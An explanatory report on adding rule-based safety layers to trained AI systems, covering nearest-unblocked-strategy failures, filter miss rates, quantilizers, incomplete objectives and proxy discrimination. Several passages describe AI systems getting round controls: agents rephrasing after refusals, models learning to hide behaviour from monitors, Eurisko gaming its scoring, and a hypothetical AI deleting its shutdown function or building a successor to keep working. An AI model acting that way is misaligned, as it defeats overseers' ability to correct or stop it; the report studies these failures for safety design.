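# What happens when rule-based safety layers are added to trained AI systems

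## What a safety layer is and what it leaves unchanged

A safety layer is a rule or a classifier that engineers add around a trained AI system without changing the system itself. Engineers often try this fix first because a rule is quick to write and easy to inspect, while retraining is slow and can disrupt behaviour that already worked.

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot to carry parcels across a housing estate as fast as possible, and the robot takes short cuts across lawns. After the resident at number 12 complains, the company adds a rule to the control software that blocks any movement that would put a wheel on that lawn. The robot then stays off the lawn at number 12 but crosses the one at number 14.

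The rule worked exactly as written, but the outcome is still poor, and naming the parts of the system helps explain why. The *policy* is the trained part, which maps what the system observes (here a map, a camera image and an address) to an output or an action. In their textbook on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical score, Barto and Sutton call the policy the core of an agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. The score is the *reward*, a single number the system receives at each step. When an action brings low reward, training may change the policy so that it selects a different action in that situation next time.

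Suppose the robot earns 20 points for each delivery and loses 1 for each minute on the way. Crossing the lawn at number 12 takes four minutes and scores 16, crossing the lawn at number 14 takes five and scores 15, and using the pavement takes nine and scores 11. These scores include no penalty for crossing grass. The new rule blocks the first route but doesn't change the other two scores, so the policy switches to the lawn at number 14, a pattern known in alignment theory as the nearest unblocked strategy.

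A policy need not have learned to pursue the reward. Its *learned objective* is whatever training has led it to pursue, which may differ from what the designers wanted. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward there, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which one the agent had learned. Similarly, if the robot is trained on a flat estate, where the shortest route is also the quickest, nobody could tell which of the two its policy pursues until it meets a hill. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, the system's output depends on the learned objective and no longer on the reward.

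This report uses *learned optimizer* to mean a trained policy that selects among options by how well they serve an objective. Under Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system does this. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are likewise optimized by training but do no optimizing themselves. The looser sense is enough for the lawn problem, because when one option is removed, the policy picks the next best by the same standard.

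Machine-learning engineers use "learned optimizer" in a different sense, to mean a network that trains another network. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) gives the basic step as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ, where θ stands for the parameters of the network in training and gₜ is an update that the second network computes from the gradient. *Celo2* (2026) describes a learned rule of this kind that took 4.5 GPU-hours to train and then outperformed a well-tuned version of Adam, the usual hand-designed rule, in training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Blocking some of the updates such a network can pick is a separate subject from blocking routes across a housing estate.

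### Where a layer can attach

A trained policy with parameters θ turns an observation into an internal representation (the numbers passing through the middle of the network) and then into an output. In many systems, other software then acts on the output. Engineers can intervene at any of these points.

A bank can delete the applicant's sex from a loan application at the **input**, before the model reads it. This is called feature masking, and the obvious worry is that other permitted fields, known as proxy variables, carry the same information. A written instruction, such as one telling an office assistant never to email customer data, is also input, but it is not a safety layer in the sense used here. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a prompt makes a violation less likely but doesn't stop the action if the agent proposes it anyway.

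Layers that read the model's **internal representation** are newer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that read the model's hidden states while it processes a prompt and score whether the prompt is a request for help with a cyberattack. If the score is above a set threshold, the system can step in instead of letting the model continue. The probe adds little computation because the model has to compute those hidden states anyway. Google has put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini.

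The best-known layer on **outputs** is probably the one in Google Photos. In 2015 the app labelled photographs of a Black software developer and his friend as gorillas, and Google stopped it from applying that label to anything. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported a test with 44 images, in which the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Two former employees traced the original error to a training set with too few photographs of Black people, a problem that banning a label does not fix. The reporters also tried Google Lens, a newer image search tool. Shown a gorilla, Lens did not name it but brought up pictures of other gorillas, which suggests that the system could still recognize the animal and that only the word was missing. Removing the label may still have been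 sensible. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended removing it, at least for a while, because few people need to search for gorillas and the insult was grave.

Finally, a layer can sit between the policy and its **actions**. A company that gives its office assistant no permission to send email has built one, and so has the robot company with its rule about number 12. The refusal to carry out a proposed action is a *veto*. Some layers correct the action instead. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used the term "safety layer" for a calculation placed on top of a policy that controls a physical machine, such as a robot arm or the cooling system of a data centre. If the policy proposes action μ(s) in state s, the layer carries out the action a that solves

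minimize ½‖a − μ(s)‖² subject to cᵢ(s, a) ≤ Cᵢ for every i,

where each cᵢ predicts a quantity such as temperature and Cᵢ is its limit. In words, it makes the smallest change that keeps every limit. A robot whose policy proposes 2 metres per second under a limit of 1.5 will travel at 1.5, right up against the limit, and not at some more cautious speed.

A safety layer can use more than one of these attachment points. The Gemini probe reads the internal state and interferes with the output. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, allow for a supervisor that decides whether an action may go ahead by inspecting a network's hidden activations. They also use separate names for the policy the network specifies and the policy carried out after the supervisor intervenes, since an observer who watches only the robot's wheels sees the second and can easily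 mistake it for the first.

θ stays the same wherever the layer attaches. Retraining changes θ, and with it the scores the policy gives to lawns in general, including lawns that nobody thought to list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction for general-purpose AI, between safeguards "baked into the model parameters" and external ones that monitor or control a system in use. Retraining has its own failures, many of which the report lists, but it is at least aimed at the part of the system that produced the behaviour.

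### What a layer lets through

The rule about number 12 is a *blocklist*, which forbids what it names and permits everything else. The company could instead have used an *allowlist*, which permits only what it names, to confine the robot to pavements and marked crossings. An omission from a blocklist can let the system do something harmful, while an omission from an allowlist can stop it from doing something useful, so that a parcel arrives late or the assistant cannot finish a task.

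Allowlists are the safer choice when someone can write a good one, but each item is still checked separately. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent whose allowlist includes reading a database and sending email. Both actions are ordinary, but together they let the agent send confidential records outside the organization. They add that restrictions can lead an agent to act in ways nobody anticipated, although their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

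Where the layer is a classifier, its misses have a standard measure. The *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful cases that the layer lets through:

false-negative rate = harmful cases missed ÷ all harmful cases.

Its counterpart, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the layer blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases false positives. Kramár and colleagues gave false positives the most weight when they chose their threshold, because requests from people defending computer systems look very much like requests from people attacking them.

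A classifier's false-negative rate depends partly on which harmful cases turn up. Suppose the robot company replaces its rule with a camera meant to recognize any lawn. Of the lawn crossings that the policy proposes, 95% come in daylight, when the camera misses 2%, and 5% come at dusk, when it misses 62%. The overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 62%, or 5%. If all the crossings moved to dusk, the same camera would miss 62% of them. In the Gemini work, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which is a milder form of the same problem, though no policy was searching for gaps in the probes.

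### Three situations

Whether the crossings do move to dusk depends on what reaches the policy about the layer, and on whether training continues.

**The policy is fixed and receives no information about the layer.** The robot's policy proposes a route over the lawn at number 12 every morning, and the software refuses it each time. Engineers can then have the software take the policy's next-ranked route (masking) or substitute a manoeuvre of their own (replacement). The camera does not affect when the policy proposes the lawn, so a 5% miss rate measured last month is a fair forecast for next month, provided the estate and the deliveries stay much the same. This is the easiest case to analyse, because a fixed rule and a fixed policy together form one fixed system, which engineers can test as a whole.

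**The policy is fixed but can observe or infer the layer.** If the robot's map marks the forbidden lawn, or the software sends back the reason for a refusal, a policy that plans routes can plan around the rule without any change to θ. Agents built on language models are often in this position, since a refusal usually comes back as text in the model's next input. *KAIJU* (2026), a design for controlling such agents, treats this as a weakness, because a model that can read the reason for a refusal can rephrase the command or try another tool. It therefore reports only that a step failed, which brings the agent partway back to the uninformed case.

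Yet the same information can help an agent comply. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a layer that checks an agent's tool calls. Giving the reason for each denial cut the number of blocked calls across all the models from 983 to 719. Some of those denials had an honest remedy, such as looking up the customer first, and agents found it more often when they had the reason (48 times, up from 34). The lawn rule has no such remedy because it forbids the quick way and leaves only a slow one.

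How a fixed policy responds to a refusal also seems to depend on its earlier training. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports on agents with frozen parameters and a search tool that could refuse when it had nothing relevant to return. For three of the agents, the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded the answer "unknown", declined in under 1% of cases and kept giving wrong answers. Training rewards can't be the whole explanation, though, because two of Anthropic's larger models also mostly ignored the refusals.

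**The policy is still learning while the layer operates.** Suppose the company retrains the robot every night on the day's deliveries. Each refusal delays the robot and loses it points, so training favours whatever leads to fewer refusals. The robot might learn to use the pavement, or it might learn to cross the lawn at dusk. In the second case the miss rate climbs from 5% towards 62%, even though nobody planned this and the policy contains no real plan. The outcome depends partly on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt show that some algorithms learn as though the overrides did not exist, while others learn to avoid them.

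Developers can also accidentally create this situation by feeding the layer's verdicts back into training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) advises caution about using a monitor as a training signal, because the system may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar warning about monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

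### A hostile user is a different problem

In all three situations, the pressure on the layer comes from the policy. Much of the work on filters for language models instead deals with a user who wants forbidden help and keeps rewording the request until the filter misses it. The Gemini probes are meant to defend against such users. Shah and colleagues call this problem misuse and separate it from misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, because the two need different defences. A company can respond to misuse by suspending a user's account or limiting a dangerous capability to vetted customers, but neither step helps with the robot, which has no user trying to get it onto the grass. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the system as an untrusted insider.

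The insider of concern here is a robot whose learned objective ranks a forbidden outcome above the permitted ones. The robot does not have to deceive anyone or have anything that amounts to an intention.

This affects how far evidence carries over from one problem to the other. The success rate of attacks on a chatbot's filter depends on the attackers' effort and skill, so it is weak evidence about a policy whose own objective rewards the blocked result on every task, even when nobody is attacking. Such evidence can also understate how well a filter would work elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues concede that their probes do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them, but a filter with that weakness may be adequate for a photo classifier, which does not search for ways around it.

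## Why a blocked optimizer often picks a close variant

The delivery robot's switch from one lawn to the next follows a pattern that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), analysed in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. The argument has four premises:

1. The blocked option scored highest by the system's own standard.
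2. Options similar to it score nearly as well.
3. The rule does not cover all of those similar options.
4. The system searches widely enough to find one that the rule misses.

If all four hold, the system's next choice will be a close variant of the blocked one, and probably harmful for the same reason.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then its programmers give it more computing power, which widens its range of possible plans, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from any plan in which the AI administers heroin, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalize every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts planning research into a new one. They penalize the forcible use of any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to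 do the injecting, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements for heroin. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and everything looks fine. Later it becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, and it notices that it could alter human brains to make them produce their own opiates.

The programmers in this story use penalties rather than vetoes. A veto is stronger in that it blocks the heroin plan at any score, while a 100-point penalty doesn't change the choice if that plan leads the next-best plan by 150 points. But neither changes the order of the remaining plans.

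Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the page that a system built to maximize something, minus a list of bad solutions, looks "totally doomed", and that he expected reasonable engineers to build something else. Yudkowsky suggested that they really disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options. A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* argued that the failures Arbital predicts hardly matter for present language-model agents, giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. That comment was mostly about resisting shutdown. Some agents do try a second tool after a refusal, which is a much less drastic failure. Still, both objections make it fair to ask how closely a given policy resembles a maximizer, because that greatly affects how well a filter works.

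### A filter that misses 1%

Suppose a system can choose from 1,000 plans. Of these, 100 are harmful, and every harmful plan outscores all 900 safe ones. A filter permits every safe plan and misses each harmful plan with probability 1%, independently of the others. On average, one harmful plan gets through, leaving about 901 permitted plans. A system that chose one of these at random would choose a harmful plan about 0.1% of the time.

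A system that takes the top-scoring permitted plan will pick a harmful one whenever the filter has missed at least one of the 100. The filter catches all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so

P(top permitted plan is harmful) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The plans and the filter are the same in both cases, yet the second system is more than 500 times as likely to do harm. More generally, if the filter's miss rate is m and k harmful plans outscore the best safe plan, the probability of harm is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. Harmful plans that score below the best safe plan don't affect this probability, because the system never reaches them.

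| Change to the example | Chance that the top permitted plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| The filter misses 0.1% of harmful plans, not 1% | 10% |
| Only 5 harmful plans outscore the best safe one | 5% |
| Scores have nothing to do with harm | 0.1% |
| Every safe plan outscores every harmful one | 0% |

If plans' scores are unrelated to harm, the filter works about as well as you would expect from its miss rate, cutting the risk from 10% to 0.1%. In the original example, where harmful plans score higher, it cuts the risk from 100% to 63%.

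The 63% also depends on the misses being independent, which real misses often aren't. Suppose all 100 harmful plans use the same trick, and the filter has a 1% chance of missing that trick. Then the risk is only 1%. If the filter instead misses exactly one plan in every hundred, the risk is 100%. And if the filter and the plans stay the same from day to day, 63% is the chance that the filter has a gap, and a system that finds the gap will keep using it.

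### Do similar plans score similarly?

The second premise is that the score varies smoothly between similar plans. Suppose the score changes by at most L points for each unit of distance between two plans, and a rule blocks everything within distance r of the top-scoring plan. A plan just outside the blocked region then scores at most L × r points less than the top-scoring plan. If the best safe plan trails by more than that, the optimizer picks the close variant. In the housing estate example, the second lawn scores one point less than the robot's top-scoring plan, and the pavement scores five points less.

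A close variant does not always score well, because some objectives are not smooth. A password with one wrong character, for example, fails completely. Yudkowsky's counterexample is tic-tac-toe, where a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the whole board to confirm that no other square has the same effect. Plans also count as similar here only if they earn their score in the same way, even if they look different. Paying a nurse to inject heroin is similar in this sense to building an injection machine, because both produce happiness through the drug.

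Social media gives some evidence that scores can stay high right up to a rule's edge. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Zuckerberg (2018) reported that wherever Facebook draws the line on what it allows, people on average engage more with a post as it gets closer to that line. A feed that ranks posts by engagement will therefore favour posts just inside the rules, and if Facebook moved the line, the feed would favour posts just inside the new one. Packt Hub reported that Facebook responded by demoting posts close to the line, which changes the score itself, whereas a ban alone does not. Zuckerberg was summarizing his own company's research, and the people writing the posts do some of the optimizing, so this is better evidence about scores than about what a trained policy will search for.

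### A program that kept beating new rules

In 1981, Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford, designed a fleet for the national tournament of Traveller, a space-war game. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend and more than a hundred pages of rules to follow. Most entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small weapons, plus a tiny, agile ship that no reasonable enemy could hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs. Eurisko won, and the organizers rewrote the rules, including a ban on repairing damaged ships. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the organizers announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Eurisko won again,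 and Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then asked him not to enter it again.

One of the changes fits Yudkowsky's argument well. The rules required each fleet to hold some tonnage back from battle as fuel tenders, and Eurisko's fleet used warships for this, so that a damaged ship could swap places with a fresh one. The organizers made the swap slower. Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics II* (1983) concludes that the rule changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One of the new loopholes also got damaged ships out of the line, by having them fire on themselves and sink so that they wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

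The 1982 fleet as a whole fits this pattern less well. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, nearly the opposite of the year before. Eurisko did carry over a rule of thumb it had learned, which was to choose designs that are almost but not quite extreme. In the second win, therefore, the optimizer found a new loophole after the old one closed, but the new one was not especially similar to the old. A rule that blocks a bad plan and its close variants won't help if a very different bad plan scores nearly as well. Lenat also contributed a lot to the result by weeding out bad ideas every 12 hours or so of running time, and he split the credit for the first win 60/40 between himself and the program.

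Eurisko also found a gap in Lenat's own scoring system. It rated its rules by how useful they had been, and one new rule quickly reached almost the maximum rating. Lenat eventually worked out that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Tricks of this kind were hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. Lenat solved this by adding a small block of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify, which blocked all such tricks at once.

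### Covering the whole class

One reply to the third premise is to write a broader rule, which works when the harmful class is easy to describe and detect. For example, "Do not cross grass" covers every lawn on the estate, so it solves the company's problem if the robot can recognize grass reliably.

Many classes of things are hard to define in a rule. Yudkowsky points out that "poisonous" is one word to a person, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated shape. A rule broad enough to cover such a set will also forbid things people want. In the happiness story, the programmers have to adjust their ban on drugs so that the AI doesn't try to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.

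Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem *patch-resistant* if most simple fixes fail to remove it and only make it reappear elsewhere. This can happen because the incentive behind the problem survives the patch. Suppose programmers give an AI a shutdown function. The AI deletes it, since it can achieve almost any goal more easily while running. They penalize the deletion, so the AI writes a second function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalize running after a shutdown, so the AI builds a separate agent to continue its work while it is off. Patch resistance can also arise because the goal is too complicated for a short description, as when programmers ask for smiles and the AI proposes to hold people's lips in place with metal pins.

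Patch-resistant problems can have solutions. Yudkowsky compares them to an old difficulty in AI research. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which also sets off alarms. Researchers who tried to express this in formal logic kept having to add special cases. Bayesian networks made the special cases unnecessary because they represent causes directly, so a single model yields both inferences. By analogy, a long and growing blocklist may be a sign that the rules use the wrong concepts.

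Yudkowsky recommends confining a system to approved kinds of plan. In the 1,000-plan example, if engineers could vouch for 50 of the safe plans and permitted only those, they would reduce the risk to zero, however the system ranked the rest. They would also give up the other 850 safe plans, some of which might be much better than the 50. If engineers have a formal model of the environment, a shield can check each action for them.

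The system could also work out the broad rule for itself. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, imagined a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners add the patch "don't break any white vases", and it breaks a blue one. They forbid breaking blue vases, then red ones, then mauve-turquoise ones. Armstrong proposed giving the robot these patches as examples so it could learn the rule they share, that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first patch takes some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light. He also hoped that a system given enough varied patches could infer quite different prohibitions, such as one on imprisoning small children. He left open whether it would instead learn to manipulate the person writing the patches.

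One commenter was optimistic, arguing that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that generalize. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break vases unless they are blue", so the loophole would be harder to learn than the rule. The reply was that this works only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people deliver reward by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of everything the system has seen may be the wrong rule, "get the button pressed". Another commenter thought the patches were unrealistic, since a child whose grandfather shouts about a broken white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed, and engineers who patch chatbots know when to write a more general patch or fix the model. The reply was that the vase patches were only an illustration.

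Engineers could use the patches to retrain the robot or to train a classifier that vetoes its actions. The classifier's misses would carry the same risk as those of the filter above.

### Limited search, and optimizers that stop short of the maximum

The fourth premise is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the system in the 1,000-plan example evaluates only 10 plans, drawn at random, and takes the best permitted one. Each draw has a 0.1% chance of being a harmful plan that the filter misses, so the overall risk is about 1%. With the same filter, the risk rises to about 10% with 100 draws and 63% when the system evaluates all 1,000 plans. This is why each patch in the happiness story seems to work until the AI becomes more capable, and why testing a filter on a weak system is weak evidence of how well it will work on a stronger one.

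Engineers could also limit how hard the system optimizes. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Because it only samples within that fraction, it chooses any given action at most 1/q times as often as γ does. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and no cost is negative, then

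expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of γ.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore costs at most 10 times as much, on average, as acting on the base distribution.

In the 1,000-plan example, let γ be a random choice among the roughly 901 plans that the filter permits. The top 10% is about 90 plans, of which one on average is harmful, so the risk is about 1.1%. Picking only from the top 1% raises the risk to about 11%, still far below 63%. Without the filter, however, the top 10% of all 1,000 plans consists of exactly the 100 harmful ones, so the quantilizer does harm every time. The bound still holds, but it is useless because 10 times the base rate of 10% is 100%. A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution, and here the filter makes that distribution safe by removing most of the harmful plans.

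MIRI lists other weaknesses, including that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a quantilizer picks again from the top 10% at each of five steps, it may follow a particular sequence of actions up to 10⁵ times as often as the base distribution would. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the error in the score. The guarantee holds if the score overstates how well an action really does, but it requires a limit on how far the score can understate it.

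Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, with human play as the base distribution. In the pinball task, a system trained to maximize the score could trap the ball bouncing between two bumpers, which Carey counted as unwanted. The maximizers exploited the given score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the true measure. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, the quantilizers did somewhat worse in two tasks, and in the third only the strictest one, which copied the top 1% of play, was clearly better.

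Quantilizers are also difficult to build. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, described how to train one as an open problem. Developers already use a similar idea when training language models, often penalizing a model for drifting too far from a reference model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives a bound for models that learn from automatically checked answers. If the model stays close to the reference, as measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ), its chance of exploiting errors in the checker cannot rise far above the reference model's. As with γ, this implies a low risk only if the reference model rarely exploited the checker.

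### When the objective leaves something out

The harmful plans discussed so far happened to score well. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect this. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can give a robot an objective that includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.

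Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers include only those two in the objective. A system that maximizes their sum pushes each to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

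If a safety layer then requires diversity to stay at 5 or above, the best the system can do is about 6.1 each for revenue and engagement, which brings the total to 17.2. The rule recovers more than half of the loss, but well-being is still zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is general. If the optimization settles at some final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could still trade a little of an omitted attribute for more of something in its objective, so it would not have finished. In the recommendation example the decline stops at zero, but a second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. Under two conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, the states that are both possible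 and at least as good as any given level must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce such sets, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while the losses elsewhere continue.

The theorem assumes that the robot keeps optimizing without limit, but a delivery robot with a few dozen possible routes does not. In the recommendation example, utility rises at first and falls only as optimization continues.

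An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which an agent passes through a useful intermediate state on its way to a goal worth M points. After reaching the goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of just M/20, the agent does best by staying there forever. This small error is enough to keep it from ever reaching the goal, at least in an environment built to have such a long wait.

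Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, so that any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. This is hard without a full list of the attributes. The second is for people to revise the objective regularly so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. This leads to steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to change its objective. If the robot may be wasteful, no gain is guaranteed in their model, and the safest choice is to switch it off at once.

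## Removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs

When a bank deletes the applicant's sex from its loan applications, it hides a *protected attribute*, a characteristic that decisions are not supposed to depend on. *Fairness through unawareness* is the view that a model is fair if it does not receive the protected attribute.

This view has a problem similar to the lawn rule's, although a credit model doesn't search for a workaround. Training adjusts the weight on each remaining field until the model predicts past outcomes as well as it can. If sex helps predict those outcomes and some remaining fields are proxy variables for sex, training will put weight on those proxies.

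Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, use the term *redundant encoding* for cases where the remaining data contain the hidden attribute in another form. They write that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a gay man's Facebook profile almost surely doesn't hide that he is gay, because an informal study had already predicted this about men from their male friends' sexual preferences. Such an encoding can affect decisions even if nobody knows it exists. In redlining, an older example, lenders refused or limited services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour.

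### Proxies that are present and proxies in use

Many harmless inputs correlate with race or sex, so the presence of a proxy is weak evidence of discrimination. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes whether a variable can stand in for an attribute from how a model uses that variable, and warns that an auditor who checked only the first could flag a great many features as discriminatory.

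Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, illustrate the difference between an input that could reveal race and one that is used in place of race. In their example, a bank receives applications from four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank refuses everyone from the two mostly Black zip codes, it is using zip code in place of race. If it accepts one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburban, it is not using zip code that way, even though zip code could still reveal an applicant's race.

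A bank could also disguise its use of the proxy. Suppose it records how interested each applicant seems in a loan, and interest is unrelated to race. In mostly white zip codes, it accepts the interested applicants and refuses the rest. In mostly Black ones, it refuses the interested applicants and accepts the rest, who will probably turn the loan down. If half the applicants in each area are interested, approval rates are the same for both races, and an auditor who compares only those rates will find nothing wrong. Datta and colleagues therefore look inside the model for an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. They leave it to people to judge whether a particular use is acceptable, since the law allows some for business necessity.

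Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define use through an imagined experiment. Someone changes the proxy, for example the name on a job application, and lets the change work through everything that the name affects. A model with output R is free of proxy discrimination if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the proxy P takes:

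Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′,

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value.

Hiding a proxy for a protected attribute, such as a person's name, provably removes the proxy's effect if the proxy does not affect any other input, but that condition can easily fail. Suppose employers have long made fewer offers to people with a certain name, so those people have two years less experience on average, and the model adds 3 points for each year of experience. With the name hidden, they still score 6 points lower on average. A model that receives the name can add the 6 points back, so in this case removing the proxy's effect requires keeping the proxy as an input.

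### How much of a hidden attribute comes back

Suppose a company trains a model to predict how its managers would rate job applicants. The managers have always taken g points off the rating of anyone in group A, and the groups do not differ in any other way that matters to the ratings. Write A = 1 for members of the group and A = 0 for everyone else. If everyone else averages 60, past ratings are

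Y = 60 − gA + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to the group and to the other inputs, X. The company hides A and keeps X. The model that best predicts the ratings then gives each applicant the average rating of people with the same inputs:

Ŷ = 60 − g × p(X),

where p(X) is the share of people with inputs X who belong to group A. The average gap between the groups' predictions is therefore

gap = g × (average p inside group A − average p outside it).

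Because A is always 0 or 1, the difference in brackets equals the covariance of p and A divided by the variance of A. And because p is the average of A among people with the same inputs, its covariance with A equals its own variance. The difference is therefore Var(p) ÷ Var(A). This ratio is R², the share of the variation in A that the remaining inputs explain, so

gap = g × R².

Suppose past ratings average 50 in group A and 60 in the other group, so g is 10. The groups are equal in size, and the only other input is a neighbourhood flag that matches an applicant's group 80% of the time. In the flagged neighbourhood, 80% of applicants belong to group A, so the average past rating is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60, or 52. Elsewhere it is 58. The model therefore predicts 52 for 80% of group A and 58 for the rest, an average of 53.2. The other group's average prediction is 56.8. The gap is 3.6 points,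 which matches the formula's result for an R² of 0.36.

| How often the flag matches the group | Prediction in the flagged neighbourhood | Prediction elsewhere | R² | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 52 | 58 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 50.5 | 59.5 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| 100% | 50 | 60 | 1 | 10 |

Hiding the attribute narrows the gap but moves part of the penalty onto other people. With the 80% flag, applicants outside group A who live in the flagged neighbourhood lose 8 points, though the managers would not have penalised them. Members of group A who live elsewhere lose only 2 points instead of the 10 the managers would have taken off.

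Adding inputs can leak more information about A, because an extra input cannot make the best prediction of A worse. Three flags that each match the group 80% of the time, with independent errors, have a combined R² of 0.66 and produce a gap of 6.6 points, although none is a better proxy than the single flag was. Datta and colleagues expect that enough inputs will together predict any protected class. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the Iowa Law Review, expect discrimination by proxy to become a more fundamental challenge to the law as AI systems improve and datasets grow.

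The company could also try to delete the proxies. Datta and colleagues point out that banning every set of inputs that predicts a protected class would rule out most machine-learned models. Deleting only some of the proxies can increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which two variables jointly acted as a proxy. Removing one of them and retraining the model raised measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

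Leakage occurred in a résumé screener that Amazon built and later abandoned. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* reports that Amazon trained the system to predict applicants' performance from résumés with names and gender removed. The system still discriminated against women because it had learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. Amazon discovered this before using the system on real applicants, and could do so only because it still had the gender data to check against.

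### Training with the attribute, then neutralizing it

In the hiring example, the neighbourhood flag was related to the ratings only through the group, and training gave it weight because the group field was missing. If the company includes that field in training, the model can learn that group membership lowers the rating by 10 points and that neighbourhood has no additional effect. When the company uses the model, it then enters the same group value for every applicant. Neighbourhood no longer affects the prediction, and the gap is zero.

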